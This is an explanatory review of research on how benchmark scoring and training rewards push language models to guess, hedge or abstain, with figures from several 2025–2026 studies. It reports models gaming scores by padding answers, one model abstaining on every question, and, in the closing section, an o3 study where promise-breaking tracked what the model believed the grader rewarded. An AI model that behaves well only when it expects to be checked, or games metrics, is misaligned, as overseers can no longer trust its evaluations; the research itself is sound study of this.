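Vagueness is harder to measure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. "Sometime in autumn" would have been right, but a random guess at the season has a 1 in 4 chance of being right, compared with 1 in 365 for the date. One way to measure a claim's specificity is to count how many times it halves the possibilities. Naming the season halves them twice, and naming the date about 8.5 times. The vague answer is the best one if the model's evidence points only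 to autumn, and is hedging only if the model could have supplied the date.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

DeepSeek-V3 made the opposite mistake by making claims it lacked the information to support. Kalai and colleagues trace such errors partly to training on text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. In a simplified setting, they prove that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

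Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". In a review of ten influential benchmarks, nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

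The team extended this work in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*. They gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. The last two columns show the points each model would have earned per 100 questions if errors had cost one point or three:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 |
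|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −209.8 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it made nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini made fewer errors because it declined to answer more often. When instructed to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. The additional guesses gave GPT-5-mini some more correct answers, but only about one in eleven was right, so declining had mostly been justified.

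### Charging for errors

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the grading rule to each question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs:

> t / (1 − t)

With a threshold of t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold.) A model with probability p of being right can then expect p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points for answering:

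| Chance of being right | Answer, errors cost nothing | Answer, errors cost 3 | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Awarding 0.75 points for an abstention and deducting nothing for errors creates the same incentive.

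Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the US SAT used them for years. The proposal's main addition is to state the penalty in the question. The right penalty depends on the use, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. If the penalty is secret, a model can lose points for misjudging how heavily wrong answers count. Stating it lets a good model guess freely when the penalty is low and leave uncertain questions unanswered when it is high.

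Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. An answer given under a threshold also reveals less than a stated probability. At t = 0.75, an answer the model considers 76% likely to be correct looks the same as one it considers 99% likely.

The researchers tested how the grading rule affects whether a developer would adopt a simple safeguard. Four leading models from 2025 answered each SimpleQA question twice, then compared their two answers and abstained if the answers disagreed. The published scores with and without a one-point penalty imply these approximate shares:

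| | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

For all four models, the check removed more wrong answers than right ones but produced no new right answers, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the grading rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, the model used the comparison to choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so accuracy also rose a little.

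Penalties can also make silence the best available policy. When the penalty was three or nine points per error, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though they were given the rule. They would have scored higher by answering nothing. An evaluator therefore needs to test several penalties and report correct answers separately from errors.

### Training models to abstain

Developers can build the same penalties into training. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" a value r that the researchers varied. Answering then pays when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. The last two columns give the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

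| r | Answering pays above | Qwen-3-4B | Granite-3.3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

Before training, and without the option to abstain, Qwen got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong. At r = 0.3, it gave 22 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also nearly 20 fewer right ones. The share of its answers that were right still rose from 67.5% to 82%, so its abstentions were somewhat selective. Granite, with the same reward, abstained on every question and so made no errors. The test had only about 100 questions, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

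On open-ended maths problems, Granite almost never answered "I don't know", so training had almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training, it got 66% right, up from 46%, and never abstained. Jha and colleagues then trained another copy on examples in which they had replaced 30% of the answers with "I don't know", and rewarded it in the same way. This copy got 35% right and 26% wrong. They point out that its error rate is half the original model's. Compared with the copy that never abstained, however, it gave 8 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and 31 fewer right ones.

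Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared two approaches with Qwen3-14B. They trained some copies to choose between answering and abstaining. For the other approach, they left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to judge which of its answers to show. The selector learned from 8,000 of the model's own answers, marked right or wrong. The researchers tested both on 2,000 trivia questions, with thresholds of 65% and 85%. Their figures for coverage and for errors among the answers given imply these averages:

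| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45.3% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| Best-scoring reinforcement learning variant | 21.5% | 6.1% | 72.4% |
| Original model's own confidence, recalibrated | 15.6% | 4.6% | 79.8% |
| Trained selector | 26.4% | 4.5% | 69.1% |

Reinforcement learning removed most of the wrong answers and more than half of the right ones. The four variants tested differed in how they grouped answers and set penalties, but none was reliably better than the others.

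The selector gave 11 more correct answers per 100 questions than the recalibrated confidence did, with about the same number of wrong ones. Both methods chose from identical answers, so the gain came entirely from withholding fewer correct ones. Most of the gain came at the 85% threshold, where the recalibrated confidence let through only two of 2,000 answers.

Terven and colleagues also explain one difficulty with training a model to abstain. Under their scoring, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and an abstention 0. Raising the threshold t lowers the reward for every answer by the same amount. Training compares each reward with the average for its group of responses, so if the model answered every time, the average falls equally and the change cancels out. The model can learn from the higher threshold only in groups that mix answers with abstentions.

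The selector did less well on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. It answered 9.5% of them and got 43% of those answers wrong, so it scored below a system that never answers. Grading errors may explain part of this, because the automatic grader accepted only listed wordings. A partial human review found correct answers that the grader had marked wrong, and correcting these grades raised the selector's score, but not above zero.

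In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), researchers at ByteDance tried to train one model to follow any threshold. They first put a random threshold t in each training prompt and penalized errors by t/(1 − t). But the threshold barely affected the model's refusals, and the model often refused even when errors carried no penalty.

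They then trained the model to state a confidence c and applied the threshold afterwards, showing the answer only if c was at least t. To get a single reward, they rescaled the points so that a right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and silence 2t − 1. They then averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

> reward = 2c − c² if the answer is right, −c² if it is wrong

This is exactly the reward used in RLCR, so training a model to state calibrated confidence also prepares it for every possible penalty.

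The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems and tested it on 100 very hard ones. It solved 39.5%, compared with 36.1% after ordinary training, a difference that may be due to chance. Its decisions about when to answer improved much more. With a threshold of 50%, it either gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one on 78% of problems, up from 39%. Never answering would have scored about 60%.

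Wu and colleagues write that the small model surpassed GPT-5, but they are comparing how much each model improved its own ratio of right to wrong answers by abstaining. GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems, so it was still far more useful to someone who needed solutions.

A model may also fail to abstain when it has the information to do so. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, gave ten models questions that nobody could answer from the information available. Just before writing, the models leaned towards answering 27% of them on average (range 11% to 41%). Yet their internal activity contained signals that separated answerable from unanswerable questions. A small classifier that read those signals made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often. It also cut unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5, which suggests that models could abstain more accurately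 without abstaining more often.

### Changing only the prompt

A developer can change the incentive without training the model. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks with prompts that praised either caution or competence. Praise for caution reduced confident errors but increased hedging. Accuracy improved only modestly, and only when the model reasoned at length. Praise for competence made the answers shorter and riskier.

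Requests for references had a similar effect. When the prompt allowed the model to express uncertainty, the model tended to give no paper identifiers (DOIs). When the prompt demanded exactly three DOIs, the model supplied correctly formatted references with hedges. Neither prompt produced reliable references. The study covers only one model, so others may respond differently.

### Long answers

In a long answer, a model can stay silent about part of the question. Kalai and colleagues suggest that their framework could count a biography as wrong if it contains any falsehood, though they add that degrees of error would be more natural. The strict rule favours short answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, a biography with five claims has a 77% chance of containing no errors, and one with six has a 74% chance. At a threshold of 75%, the model should stop after five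 claims, even though it is 95% sure of the sixth.

Grading claims separately avoids this problem but allows other evasions. Suppose a biography of Einstein contains ten claims, six of which have support. The table shows its factual precision and its F1@20, the SAFE score that gives full credit for quantity at 20 supported facts:

| Version | Supported claims | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
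| Original | 6 of 10 | 60% | 0.40 |
| Without the four unsupported claims | 6 of 6 | 100% | 0.46 |
| Original plus ten trivial claims | 16 of 20 | 80% | 0.80 |

Removing unsupported claims helps readers, but a model can seldom identify them exactly. If it removes every claim with low confidence, it will also remove true ones. Padding is an easier way to raise the score because F1@20 rewards quantity. Adding ten statements such as "Einstein was a person" doubles the score, and repeating one true fact ten times would do the same if the splitter counted every repetition.

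To block padding, an evaluator has to count each fact once and ignore facts that hold for almost anyone. It also has to check relevance, because a model can fill a biography with well-documented physics instead of facts about the subject's life. A training reward that leaves out any of these checks gives the model an easy way to raise its score.

A model can also keep its doubtful claims and mark them as uncertain. Deleting an uncertain step from a maths solution would make the rest hard to follow, so Wu and colleagues had their model state a confidence for every step. An interface can then highlight the steps with low confidence. They knew only whether the final answer was right, so they had to combine the step confidences into one number before scoring it.

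The first method multiplied the confidences for each step of a solution together. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, a reasonable confidence for a wrong solution, but each step still looks fairly safe. The second method used only the lowest confidence. To reach 11% this way, the model has to give at least one step 11%, so training rewards it for finding the weakest step. This method separated right steps from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for multiplication and 0.62 before training. The share of correct steps hardly changed, so training improved the warnings readers got but not the solutions themselves.

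### Proofs that can score below zero

One bad step can ruin a long mathematical proof. First Proof tests AI systems on ten research problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions are not yet public. Its October 2026 round introduced negative scores so that systems would submit nothing rather than a wrong proof. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), about 30 experts graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them.

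*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) uses a correctness scale from −1 to 1 and counts a proof as correct at 0.5 or above. Anthropic's Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems and scored zero on each. Three of the five proofs it submitted were correct. GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten right. Siege therefore had fewer failed proofs than Astra (two compared with three) but a higher failure rate among the proofs it submitted (40% compared with 30%). Five proofs are too few to show that Siege chose badly, but each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, so the five that Siege declined were within reach of current AI.

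Another system, ProofCouncil, raised its score by doing more work. It combines Astra with other models and solved nine problems, at a cost of $1,888 compared with $36 for Astra alone. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 made major errors in every proof it submitted, so the risk of a negative score did not prevent wrong answers. We can't tell from this round how much the new rule changed behaviour, because the systems had also improved since the previous round.

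The referees also scored exposition and attribution separately from correctness. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that several solutions in the previous round left out so much credit that a human author would have committed plagiarism. First Proof reports that attribution was substantially better by October, when ProofCouncil had adequate citations in seven of its ten solutions, compared with Astra's four. But a third of ProofCouncil's answers had negative average scores for exposition. Correct proofs can thus be hard to follow or hide where their ideas came from, which a score for correctness alone would not measure.

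### Do unscored claims change too?

Developers score only a small part of what a model writes, so the training is much more valuable if its effects carry over to the rest. Wu and colleagues tested their maths-trained model on SimpleQA without further training. Its accuracy stayed at about 6%, while its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. With a confidence threshold of 50%, it would still have answered at least 40% of the questions wrongly, compared with at least 79% before training. Some of the caution therefore carried over to a new subject, much as it did with RLCR. But they still prompted the model to give a confidence, as in training, so the test doesn't show how it behaves in ordinary conversation.

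A model might also learn to be careful only where it expects a grader to reward care. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. They described these preferences in training documents because a model might recognise a description in a prompt as a test.

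Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. This table shows how often it broke the promise:

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

With training, the model became less honest in the left-hand column and more honest in the right-hand column, so its honesty depended increasingly on what it believed would earn a reward. An evaluator who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that training had made the model more honest.

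Across 14 coding tests, the late versions also followed the grader's supposed taste in programming style more than the early ones did. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, this trend was weak or absent. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had been trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

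These experiments are indirect evidence about scored claims, because they measured broken promises and coding style, not factual claims, and the versions of o3 lacked the safety training that a released model would get. Still, they show why good calibration on a test may not carry over to conversation. If a model gives careful probabilities because it expects a grader to reward them, that reason disappears when it believes nobody will check.
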